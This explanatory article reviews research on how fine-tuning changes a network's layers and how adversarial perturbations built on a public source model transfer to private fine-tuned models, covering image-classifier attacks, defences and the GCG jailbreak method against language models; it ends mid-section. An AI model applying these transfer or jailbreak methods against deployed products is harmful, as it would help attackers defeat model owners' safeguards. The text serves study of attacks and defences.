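# Do large language models keep their low-level layers unchanged when they are fine-tuned?

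## Layers, fine-tuning and two meanings of "unchanged"

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on new data, usually far less data than the first time, so that it does a particular job well. Most commercial uses of large language models depend on it, because few organisations can afford to train such a model from scratch. A developer such as Meta publishes a model, and other companies download it, train it on their own support transcripts or program code, and run the result as a private product. The published model is the *source model*, and the private one is the *fine-tuned model*.

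Fine-tuning can change some layers of a neural network more than others. In image classifiers, the layers nearest the input change least. Ban and Dong (2022) used this pattern in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* to fool fine-tuned image models they had never seen. Language models may be different. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat with those of five models fine-tuned from it and found it hard to identify any layers that had stayed the same.

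The answer matters for security. If fine-tuning leaves the low-level layers (those nearest the input) unchanged, a weakness in them may remain in every private model built on the same source. An attacker could use the public model's weights to prepare an attack on products whose owners keep everything else secret. Tan and colleagues point out that the attack could be ready before some of those products exist. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), a study of image networks, raises the worse possibility that the attacker publishes the source model himself and waits for others to build on it.

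### Layers in image networks and in transformers

A network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of numbers called *weights*, adds a constant vector (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The numbers the layer outputs are its *activations*, which differ from one input to the next. The vector of activations for a given input is the layer's *representation* of that input, or hidden state.

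In an image network, the first layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and objects. The intuition behind the image result is that photographs of birds and cars both contain edges, so an edge detector should need little change for a new task.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3). Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding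 plus everything the blocks so far have added. After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Researchers who write about "layer 10" of a language model usually mean the whole tenth block, and by its representation they mean the running sum after that block. That sum depends on the weights of the first ten blocks, so it can change even if fine-tuning leaves block 10's own weights unchanged. Whatever a low block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it.

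### What "pretrained" refers to

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations and usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. The final model answers questions and refuses harmful requests.

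A customer can fine-tune either kind. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, the weights start at the source model's values, and training adjusts them to raise the probability of the desired response y given the prompt x. It does this by minimising −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the response. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

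In the literature on attacking language models, "pretrained" often describes a model that has already been fine-tuned, not the raw base model. The eight "pretrained" models that Tan and colleagues study are all chat or instruction-following releases that their developers had already trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This choice makes sense because an attack on a model's refusals needs a model that refuses. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-fine-tuned" for whatever model a customer starts from, and tests raw Llama-2-7B separately as a reference. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies the earlier step, from raw base model to instruction-following model.

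Two studies of what fine-tuning does to a model's layers may cover different stages of training, one turning a raw text predictor into an assistant and the other specialising an existing assistant. Results from one stage may not hold for the other. In the chat models, Liu and colleagues found a strong relation between how sharply representations shift around a layer and how much that layer matters in later fine-tuning. In the raw Llama-2-7B, the relation was weak or absent.

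### Adversarial inputs and transfer

An adversarial input is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. For images, the alteration is typically faint noise that a person would not notice but that makes the model label a truck as an albatross. Some noise patterns are universal, meaning that the same pattern makes a model misclassify most images. Text does not allow faint noise, so attackers add or replace tokens. One standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string to a harmful request and adjusts the string token by token until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what it should refuse.

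GCG needs the model's gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input, and only someone who has the weights can compute them. The attacker has the source model's weights but not the fine-tuned model's, so the attack succeeds only if an adversarial input built on the source model also works on the fine-tuned one, which is called *transfer*. For images, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports better transfer from a source network to its fine-tuned version than between two networks trained independently.

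### Measuring change in weights and in activations

A layer can be "unchanged" in two senses. Its weights may be nearly the same in the source model and the fine-tuned model, or it may produce nearly the same activations when both models receive the same input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, also compare models by their outputs. They note that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. However, two models can produce the same outputs through quite different representations. If a fine-tuned model behaves differently from its source, at least one layer must therefore have changed, but the difference in outputs doesn't show which layers did.

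For weights, the usual measure is the L2 norm of the difference, which for a matrix also goes by the name of Frobenius norm. Subtract the old matrix W from the new matrix W′, square every entry, add the squares and take the root:

‖ΔW‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ (W′ᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ)² )

A figure for a layer depends on which of the transformer block's matrices it includes. Zhao and colleagues combine the four attention matrices and leave out the MLP, so their figure covers only part of the block.

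The norm grows with the size of the matrix. Shift every weight by 0.0001, and a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has changed by 0.10, while one of 4,096 by 4,096 has changed by 0.41. The blocks of a language model usually share one shape, so this matters less there than in image networks, whose layers vary a great deal in size. The norm also takes no account of how large the weights were to begin with. Dividing by the original norm gives the relative change:

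relative change = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

Absolute and proportional change can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose a low layer has norm 50 and moves by 0.5, and a high layer has norm 100 and moves by 0.8. The high layer has moved further, but the low layer has changed more in proportion to its norm (1% against 0.8%). Zhao and colleagues use only the absolute norm, so in their work "the top layers change most" means that those layers move furthest, not that they change most in proportion. Neither measure takes into account the inputs a layer receives, which is a serious omission.

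For activations, the simplest comparison is cosine similarity. Give both models the same input, take the vectors h and h′ at the same layer, and compute

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite; researchers average it over many inputs. It ignores length, so a layer whose activations have all doubled still scores 1. One large component can also hide changes in the others: the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) score 0.9998, although the second entry has reversed. Zhao and colleagues therefore have good reason to also report the *mean shift*, the distance between the two models' average representations. Doubling all the activations would produce a mean shift unless their average is zero.

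Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works differently. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. Take n inputs and stack the source model's activations as the rows of a matrix X and the fine-tuned model's as the rows of Y. Subtract from each column its average; this is the centring. The product XXᵀ is then an n-by-n table that gives, for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their representations, which is a measure of how alike they are at that layer. YYᵀ is the same table for the fine-tuned model. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table laid out as one long vector, and the algebra reduces it to

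CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also interprets it as a cosine. For example, a layer might have a single neuron whose activations on three inputs are −1, 0 and 1. If the activations after fine-tuning are −2, 0 and 2, CKA is 1. It is also 1 if they are 2, 0 and −2, because the inputs keep their arrangement relative to one another. If they are 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0.

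In general, CKA does not change when someone rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its neurons, or multiplies it all by one number. Kornblith and colleagues also considered ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. They rejected the idea because once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, any index of that kind gives the same score to every representation of full rank. Language models easily meet that condition, since their hidden states contain several thousand numbers and test sets often have fewer inputs.

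This tolerance is a drawback for anyone studying attacks. An adversarial input pushes activations in a particular direction, and CKA can equal 1 even if the fine-tuned model has rotated that direction into another. The score also depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. Liu and colleagues found that in Llama-2 chat models the second and third strongest directions account for most of the changes in CKA from layer to layer. A change in a direction where activations vary little barely affects the score, but an adversarial input could still use that direction. CKA scores can also be raised or lowered without much effect on what a network does.

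### How weights and activations come apart

Consider an MLP with two weight matrices, which computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Now reorder the hidden units. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, the new weights are W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ. Nothing happens to the function:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step holds because σ treats every unit alike, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P.

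For example, let W₁ have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), let W₂ be (1, 2), and let σ set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The input (1, 1) produces hidden activations (3, 1) and the output 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Swapping the two hidden units gives W₁′ the rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) and makes W₂′ equal to (2, 1). The hidden activations become (1, 3), but the output is still 2·1 + 1·3 = 5, and the swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too. The relative change in the first matrix is √2, about 141%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden activations for this input is only 0.6. Their CKA is exactly 1 over any set of inputs for which it is defined.

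*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) concludes from the same algebra that ordinary distances between weights are not meaningful. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) use the symmetry in *Git Re-Basin*, reordering one network's units to match another's before merging the two. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes similar symmetries beyond MLPs, in the channels of convolutional image networks and the attention heads of transformers. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

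A large weight distance between a fine-tuned model and its source probably does reflect real change, although the example shows that it need not. Networks trained from different random starts have their units in unrelated orders, but a fine-tuned model begins with its source's order, and small training steps have no particular tendency to change that order.

The converse problem, in which a small weight change does great damage, is more pressing. Suppose a layer's matrix is the identity matrix of size 4,096, which leaves every input unchanged and has a Frobenius norm of 64. Suppose also that the layer's inputs all lie close to one direction, given by a vector u of length 1, and that fine-tuning subtracts the matrix uuᵀ. This change has norm 1, a relative change of 1.6%, but the new output for u is u − u = 0, so the layer's response to its usual inputs nearly vanishes. If a change of the same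 norm were instead spread at random over the matrix's 16.8 million entries, the output for u would move by only about 1.6%.

Real models are less extreme than the example, but they have both of its ingredients. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. Each gradient descent update to a weight matrix is a sum of products between error signals and the layer's inputs, so plain gradient descent changes the matrix only along directions that those inputs occupy. The residual stream softens the effect somewhat, because when a block's output vanishes, the running sum keeps its other terms.

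### The chain of reasoning behind the attack

An attack through the low-level layers rests on three claims, each meant to support the next:

1. Fine-tuning leaves the weights of the low-level layers nearly as they were.
2. The same input therefore produces nearly the same low-level activations in the source model and in the fine-tuned model.
3. An input that badly distorts those activations in the source model therefore distorts them in the fine-tuned model too, and the distortion carries through to the output.

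Whether the low-level weights stay unchanged has to be measured, and the answer can depend on whether the change is absolute or relative. Inferring small changes in activations from small changes in weights is safest at the very bottom of the network. The representation after a transformer's first block depends only on the embeddings and that block's weights, so small changes have little chance to accumulate, whereas by the twentieth block they can accumulate across twenty blocks. Even at the bottom, a weight change with a small norm doesn't guarantee a small change in activations, as the subtracted uuᵀ shows.

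Similar activations in the low layers are not enough to show that a weakness survives fine-tuning. The upper layers must still respond to the distortion, and in image classifiers those are the layers that fine-tuning changes most. The weakness must also originate in the low layers. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), a study of image transformers, suggests that this depends on the pretraining. Earlier models that learned from labelled images tended to be most vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, while more recent models that learned without labels tended to be most vulnerable in their shallow layers. The study also offers evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, since the activations of a source model and its fine-tuned version agreed more closely on adversarial images than on clean ones.

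An attack can also transfer when the first claim in the chain is false. In the network with swapped hidden units, the weights are far from the originals, yet every adversarial input works exactly as before. So evidence that fine-tuning changes the weights in the low layers of language models would remove one reason to expect transfer, but it wouldn't show that transfer fails.

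## The finding in image classifiers and the attack built on it

The first claim in that chain, that fine-tuning barely moves the weights of the low layers, comes from research on image classifiers. The research began with the observation that almost every network trained on photographs has edge detectors in its first layer, usually alongside detectors for blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, remark that when a first layer learns anything else, researchers suspect bad settings or a software bug. The last layer has one output for each category, so it has to depend on the task. Features must therefore change from general to task-specific somewhere between the first layer and the last.

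### From general to specific features

To find out where, Yosinski and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, into two halves, A and B. They trained one eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B, starting from random weights. If the new network did as well as the one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for both halves.

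Layers 1 and 2 passed this test almost perfectly. Copying up to layer 3 reduced accuracy slightly, and copying more layers reduced it further. Features too specific to A caused only part of this loss. As a control, the researchers also copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy still fell when the cut came in the middle of the network, especially at layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and retraining the upper ones could not restore the fit. At layers 6 and 7 this problem had mostly disappeared, and most of the loss came from features too specific to A. The loss was also larger when the tasks were less similar. At the deepest cut, it was 8% with random halves and 25% when A held man-made objects and B natural ones.

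This experiment shows that a network can keep its first two layers unchanged with almost no loss in performance. It doesn't show whether the layers stay unchanged when training can alter them, which an attacker needs to know.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it, with every layer free to change, on several collections of 50,000 images, including chest X-rays and clip art. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice, the two resulting networks differed more in their upper layers than in their lower ones. Disturbing the weights also did more harm in the upper layers. Both results fit the general-to-specific account.

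Their comparison of activations is less clear. Between the source model and the model fine-tuned on X-rays, CKA was 0.62 after the first convolution and then 0.46, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.05 at the four later stages. The low layers changed least, as expected, but 0.62 is well below 1. It is still high for this experiment, since two networks trained on X-rays from separate random starts scored below 0.01 at the same point. On clip art, CKA started at only 0.33, fell to 0.15 and then rose to 0.50 at the last stage, so the first layer did not change least. Even in image networks, then, the first layer's activations can change considerably, including when they change less than those of later layers.

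The amount of fine-tuning data also affects how much the low layers change. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), the layer at which a network stops reusing old features and starts adapting them moves towards the input as the fine-tuning set grows. A company that fine-tunes on a very large private dataset should therefore change the source model's low layers more than a company that uses a few thousand images.

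### An attack on the first layer

Ban and Dong directly measured weight change in three source models. Two were ResNets, with 50 and 101 layers, trained with SimCLRv2, a method that needs no labels and teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. The third was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It was trained with MAE (masked autoencoding), in which the network reconstructs missing patches of an image.

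Ban and Dong computed the Frobenius norm of each layer's weight change, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, and plotted them against depth. In all three models, the change grew towards the output. Because of the rescaling, the plot shows which layers changed more, but not how much any layer changed, either in absolute terms or relative to its original weights. Ban and Dong attribute the trend to the general features of the low layers, although layer size and learning-rate settings may also have contributed.

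Their attack looks for a single pattern of noise, δ, that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible whatever the image:

maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over images x, with no entry of δ larger than 0.05 in size

Here f₁(x + δ) is the first layer's output for the altered image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit of 0.05 (the ℓ∞ budget) allows each value to change by up to about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The images x come from ImageNet, the pretraining dataset. The formula doesn't use labels, output categories or any information about the victim's task, so an attacker can prepare δ in advance.

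A short calculation shows why the effect should survive fine-tuning. Before its nonlinearity, a convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, so the altered image produces

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

The noise adds the same vector, Wδ, to the layer's response to every image. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the added vector becomes Wδ + ΔWδ. The length of the new term ΔWδ is at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of δ. If W stretches δ to ten times its length and ‖ΔW‖ is 0.5, the fine-tuned layer still stretches δ to at least 9.5 times its length. A small weight change can erase a direction that the layer passes through without amplifying, as subtracting uuᵀ from the identity matrix did. But the attack searches for directions that the layer amplifies strongly, and those take a much larger change to erase. The argument is looser for the vision transformer, because its first "layer" is a whole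 block with attention and an MLP.

The calculation covers only the first layer. Ban and Dong illustrate the effect on the rest of the network with a photograph of a car. In the fine-tuned model, the clean photograph activates regions around the tyres and lamps. Adding the noise raises activations across the whole image, which hides those regions. The illustration is helpful, but it covers only one image, and they report no similarity score between the two models' activations.

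To test the attack, they fine-tuned each source model on ten datasets, including cars, pets, food and house numbers, and added δ to the test images. They compared their method with eight baselines, which also add the same noise pattern to every image. The strongest version of their attack trains δ on random noise images as well as photographs, with varying brightness and contrast, so that δ doesn't fit ImageNet's statistics too closely.

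| Source model | Strongest version, average success | Best baseline, average success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.3% | 77.7% |

"Success" here is the error rate on the whole test set with the noise added, so it includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. These mistakes come to about 13% for the ResNet-101 models and 12% for the transformers, so they explain little of the result. The figures may also be slightly inflated because Ban and Dong saved δ at four points during its optimisation and reported whichever did best, a choice that an attacker with no access to the victim could not make.

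The noise images help, but most of the attack's effect does not depend on them. Without them, it still averages 66.9% on ResNet-101 and 94.0% on the transformer.

### Evidence for the mechanism

The attack's high success rates could have a cause other than stable low layers, since the first layer might be the weakest point in these networks with or without fine-tuning. To check, Ban and Dong divided each network into five blocks from bottom to top and aimed the attack at each block in turn. When they attacked the source model itself on ImageNet, targeting the middle blocks worked best. When they attacked fine-tuned models on the ten downstream tasks, targeting the lowest block worked best, and success fell as the target moved up.

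This is the paper's best evidence for the mechanism. The middle blocks had an advantage on the source model but lost it on the fine-tuned ones, as expected if fine-tuning rewrites them. If the first layer were simply the weakest point, attacking it would have worked best in both tests.

However, the second test changes both the victim models' weights and the kinds of image they classify. Noise aimed at an edge detector might work better on unfamiliar photographs than noise aimed at a detector for dogs' faces, even if fine-tuning changed no weights. A cleaner test would run the same attacks on the same ten tasks with the source model's layers frozen under a new final classifier.

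Ban and Dong's theoretical explanation focuses more on the images. They define *gradient alignment* as the average cosine between the directions in which two different images push δ during its optimisation. On ResNet-101, it is 0.61 for the first-layer attack but only 0.002 for UAP, an older method that pushes each image across the nearest boundary between categories. A high value means that roughly the same δ suits all the images, which makes it plausible that it will suit new ones too. The success rates fit this explanation. UAP fools the source model on 88% of ImageNet images but averages 44% after fine-tuning, whereas the first-layer attack goes from 37% to 67%. The vision transformer results fit less well. Alignment is only 0.14, and the attack's success rate is 94% on both ImageNet and the downstream tasks.

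Ban and Dong found that longer fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to the attack. On STL10, a set of images of everyday objects, a model fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through the training data) classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked ones correctly. By epoch 19, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy under attack had dropped to 29.0%. Ban and Dong describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The result counts against the idea that the source model's weakness simply fades as fine-tuning changes the weights, because longer fine-tuning should then protect the model. The upper layers may have come to depend more on the low-level activations that the noise disturbs, but Ban and Dong did not test this.

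An earlier attack targeted the network's final scores instead of its early layers. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, altered each image to change the source model's scores as much as possible, assuming that each score in the fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of them. Their noise changed the label on an average of 25.9% of test images when the victim came from the same source model, and 15.0% when the noise came from a different architecture. Sharing a source therefore helped, but not by much. These figures aren't directly comparable with Ban and Dong's, because the networks and datasets differ and the noise limit was slightly tighter. They are still low for an attack that designs new noise for every image, and the final layer is the one that a new task most needs to replace.

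### How pretraining changes the best target

Ban and Dong tested only one vision transformer in their main comparison, and it was trained with MAE. *Downstream Transfer Attack* repeats their method on three vision transformers with the same 12-block design. One was trained with MAE, another with AugReg, which uses labelled images, and the third with DINO, which compares different views of an image and needs no labels.

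The study also introduces an attack that selects which blocks of the source model to target. It starts from the image to be altered and searches for noise that changes the direction of the model's representation, as measured by the cosine similarity between clean and altered activations, averaged over the patches. The attack targets the first block first and stops if the similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks all the blocks from the fourth up at once, finds the four whose representations changed direction the most, and runs again on those four. This works because, across the three models, the researchers observed that the lower the similarity an attack reaches in the source model, the more often it fools the fine-tuned one, whichever block it targets.

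The table gives averages over ten datasets after full fine-tuning. The column for ordinary errors comes from the study's accuracy figures for clean images.

| Pretraining | Errors with no attack | Ban and Dong's attack | Attack that chooses its layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 1 |
| AugReg | 13.4% | 34.4% | 96.4% | 8 |
| DINO | 11.7% | 23.0% | 88.1% | 8 |

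The first-layer attack raises the error rate of DINO models by only about 11 percentage points. The 95.3% that Ban and Dong reported for a vision transformer therefore seems to depend largely on MAE pretraining.

The comparison between the two attacks isn't entirely fair, because Ban and Dong use one noise pattern for every image, while the newer attack adapts to each image and requires access to it. A third method in the study, NRDM, helps separate the effect of adapting to each image from the effect of the choice of layer. This older attack also adapts to each image, but it always disturbs block 8. It averages 93.6% on AugReg and 82.5% on DINO but only 71.4% on MAE, where the first-layer pattern does far better even though it doesn't adapt to each image. So the choice of layer matters a lot, and the right choice depends on the source model.

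The exact layer is less certain than the table suggests. In the study's comparison of fixed targets, block 8 was the better choice for AugReg, but in a separate measurement blocks 11 and 12 of the same model were weakest. In that measurement, DINO was weakest in blocks 7 to 9. The researchers suspect that shallow features are unusually important in MAE because its deeper blocks rebuild the picture from them step by step, whereas AugReg and DINO use their deeper blocks mainly to group images. Their broader suggestion that models trained without labels are weakest in the shallow layers does not fit DINO, which is trained without labels and is weakest in the middle layers.

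The low layers of the DINO model could stay close to the original during fine-tuning and still be of no use to the attacker, so none of this means that they change more.

The same experiments also give better evidence than the five-block test that changes in the weights matter. The researchers fine-tuned the models again with LoRA. Against DINO models, the success rate of Ban and Dong's attack rose from 23.0% to 48.7%, with increases on all ten datasets, while ordinary errors rose only from 11.7% to 13.1%. With AdaptFormer, which also freezes the original weights but adds small side networks, the success rate reached 56.7%. Only the fine-tuning method differs between these cases, since the source model, attack and tasks are the same. The attack carries over better when fine-tuning disturbs the source model less. On MAE models the success rate hardly changed, but it was already 94.7% and had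 little room to rise.

The attacks also harm models that do tasks other than classification. When the researchers attacked an object detector built on the MAE model, its average precision fell from 51.5 to 35.7 under Ban and Dong's noise and to 35.6 under their own. On a model that labels each region of a scene, the standard overlap score fell from 48.1 to 17.5 and 15.5, respectively. In both cases, Ban and Dong's first-layer attack did nearly as much harm as the newer one.

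### Later attacks on the encoder's output

Some later attacks target the final representation produced by the pretrained part of a model (the *encoder*) rather than its low layers. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) disrupt that representation as much as possible and measure the effect on several downstream tasks.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, go further by choosing the wrong answer in advance. The attacker picks a "threat image", such as a photograph of a ship, and trains a second network to produce noise for any other picture so that the encoder gives that picture the same representation as the ship. A classifier that receives only the encoder's output then can't distinguish the two and labels both as ships, even though the attacker has never seen the classifier.

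The method was tested on ten small ResNet-18 encoders, each trained by a different method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. When the attacker's network was also trained on CIFAR-10, the victim models gave the chosen label to an average of 93.4% of images from STL10 and 60.8% of images from a set of animal pictures. When the attacker's network was trained on animal pictures instead, the average for the animal set rose to 97.7%.

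In the paper's formal description, the victim is the same encoder with a new classifier on top, and the encoder's weights do not change. An attacker therefore has no reason to prefer the low layers, and the encoder's output is the natural target because every later prediction depends on it. The low layers become attractive when the owner also retrains the encoder, so the paper offers little evidence against targeting them in that case.

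### Defences for fine-tuned image models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, say that these attacks succeed because the encoder's parameters stay stable during fine-tuning. Attacking the fine-tuned model is then close to attacking a model whose weights are public. Zhou and colleagues tested four kinds of defence on a traffic-sign classifier built from public encoders, and none worked well.

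- **Distorting the input.** They tried 19 distortions, such as blur, compression and added noise, at five strengths. Even at full strength, every one except Gaussian blur left Ban and Dong's attack with a success rate above 55%. Some did more harm than the attack: simulated fog or snow at the mildest setting cut accuracy on clean images by more than half on average.
- **Pruning.** Deleting weights made little difference until at least 60% had gone, and by then the classifier had lost nearly 30 points of ordinary accuracy.
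- **Distillation.** Training a new encoder to imitate the old one left attacks with an average success rate above 50%.
- **Adversarial training of the classifier alone.** Adversarial training means showing a model attacked images with their correct labels. With the encoder frozen, attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

The low-layer account predicts the failure of the last defence, since retraining the top layers leaves the vulnerable weights unchanged. Adversarial training of the whole model changes those weights, but it can also destroy the general features that made the source model worth downloading.

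Gen-AF, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, tries to get round this in two stages. In the first, the owner trains the whole model on attacked images, with a very small learning rate for the encoder and a penalty that keeps clean images in their original positions relative to one another. In the second, the owner perturbs the weights of one layer at a time to see how much the model's robustness depends on it, then freezes the layers that matter most and trains the rest normally on clean images to recover accuracy. Across ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and six downstream datasets, the defended models classified an average of 75% of images correctly under Ban and Dong's attack. Averages for individual encoders ranged from 61% to 88%, so the choice of source model matters to the defender too.

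*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a case in which the Gen-AF defense raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%. Few companies would accept a 13-point drop in everyday accuracy to guard against an attack that may never happen.

Their alternative, ZePAD, runs three encoders side by side. Two are public encoders that were pretrained by different methods and then adversarially trained, on the theory that noise built to fool one is less likely to fool the other. The owner trains the third on clean local images. Networks tend to be more confident about inputs that resemble their training data, so ZePAD gives more weight to the encoders that are more confident about a given image. One round of adversarial training is meant to serve many downstream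 tasks. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of the undefended models on CIFAR-10 and STL10, and it rose by 9.6 points on the animal pictures. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra encoder, which was trained on the right kind of image. The owner also has to run three encoders instead of one.

How well adversarial training protects a model also depends on which attack supplies the training examples. *Downstream Transfer Attack* fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 images carrying Ban and Dong's noise. The AugReg model then classified 97.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 26.3% under the attack that chooses its layers. The DINO model did about as badly. The MAE model held up against both, at 97.1% and 96.3%, as expected if both attacks exploit the same shallow layers in that model. Training on the layer-choosing attack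 protected all three models against both attacks, with accuracy of at least 87%. However, accuracy on clean images fell to about 90% for AugReg and DINO, from nearly 99% with ordinary fine-tuning.

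## What decides how far each layer's weights move

In Ban and Dong's image models, weights changed more in layers closer to the output. In Llama 2, Tan and colleagues struggled to find any layer that had stayed the same. The difference might come from what the layers have learned, since all photographs contain edges and perhaps no feature of text is quite so universal. But the training procedure also affects how much each layer changes, and it can make the amount vary steeply across layers or stay nearly even, regardless of what they have learned. A layer's total movement depends on the gradients that reach it, how the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) turns them into steps, how many weights the layer has, and its learning rate.

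### From gradients to steps

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies each weight's gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result:

w ← w − ηg

In each step, the weight changes differ between layers in the same proportion as the gradients. If the weights in the top layer have gradients of about 0.01 and those in the bottom layer about 0.0001, the top weights move about 100 times as far, whatever the learning rate.

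Adam, the usual choice for transformers, rescales each weight's step separately. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares, and divides one by the root of the other:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so the fraction is g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by about η, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the example with gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001, both weights move about the same distance, even though one gradient is 100 times the other.

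If n weights each move by η, the L2 norm of the layer's change is η√n. A block of Llama-2-7B has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, or about 202 million weights. The square root of 202 million is about 14,200, so at a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam's first step has a norm of about 0.14 in each of the 32 blocks.

Some layers can still move further than others over a whole run, because Adam's steps add up if a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and partly cancel if the sign keeps changing. After 300 steps at a constant learning rate η, a weight whose gradient never changes sign is about 300η from its starting value. If the sign is random at each step, the typical distance is √300 η, or about 17η. For a Llama-2-7B block, the total change would be about 43 in the first case and about 2.5 in the second. Adam mostly removes differences in the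 size of the gradients between layers, but it keeps differences in how well the gradients agree from one batch of training data to the next. If the gradients agree across batches in the top layers but not in the bottom ones, the top layers will move further even under Adam.

This account of long runs is an inference from the update rule. The first-step calculation also appears in Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, who note that a layer's first movement under AdamW grows with the square root of its number of weights. (AdamW is Adam with a separate term that shrinks all weights slightly towards zero.)

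### Gradients in the first layer of image models

Kumar and colleagues also gave each of seven pretrained image models a new final classifier and computed the average gradient norm of every layer before any fine-tuning. Under SGD, this norm indicates how far the layer will move in the first step.

In the vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest. That layer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector. If someone fine-tunes such a model with SGD, the first layer should at first change faster than the layers above it, the reverse of the pattern Ban and Dong reported. The two ResNets in the set had no such outlier.

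The researchers considered two explanations. The newer networks have a different kind of first layer, and their developers had pretrained them with AdamW, whereas SGD had produced the ResNets. To separate the two, the team pretrained a ResNet-50 with each optimiser, with and without a first layer that cuts the image into patches. The type of first layer made little difference. The optimiser mattered a great deal, as the following comparison of the first layer with the others shows. (For the ResNets, "first layer" means the first convolution and the group of layers after it.)

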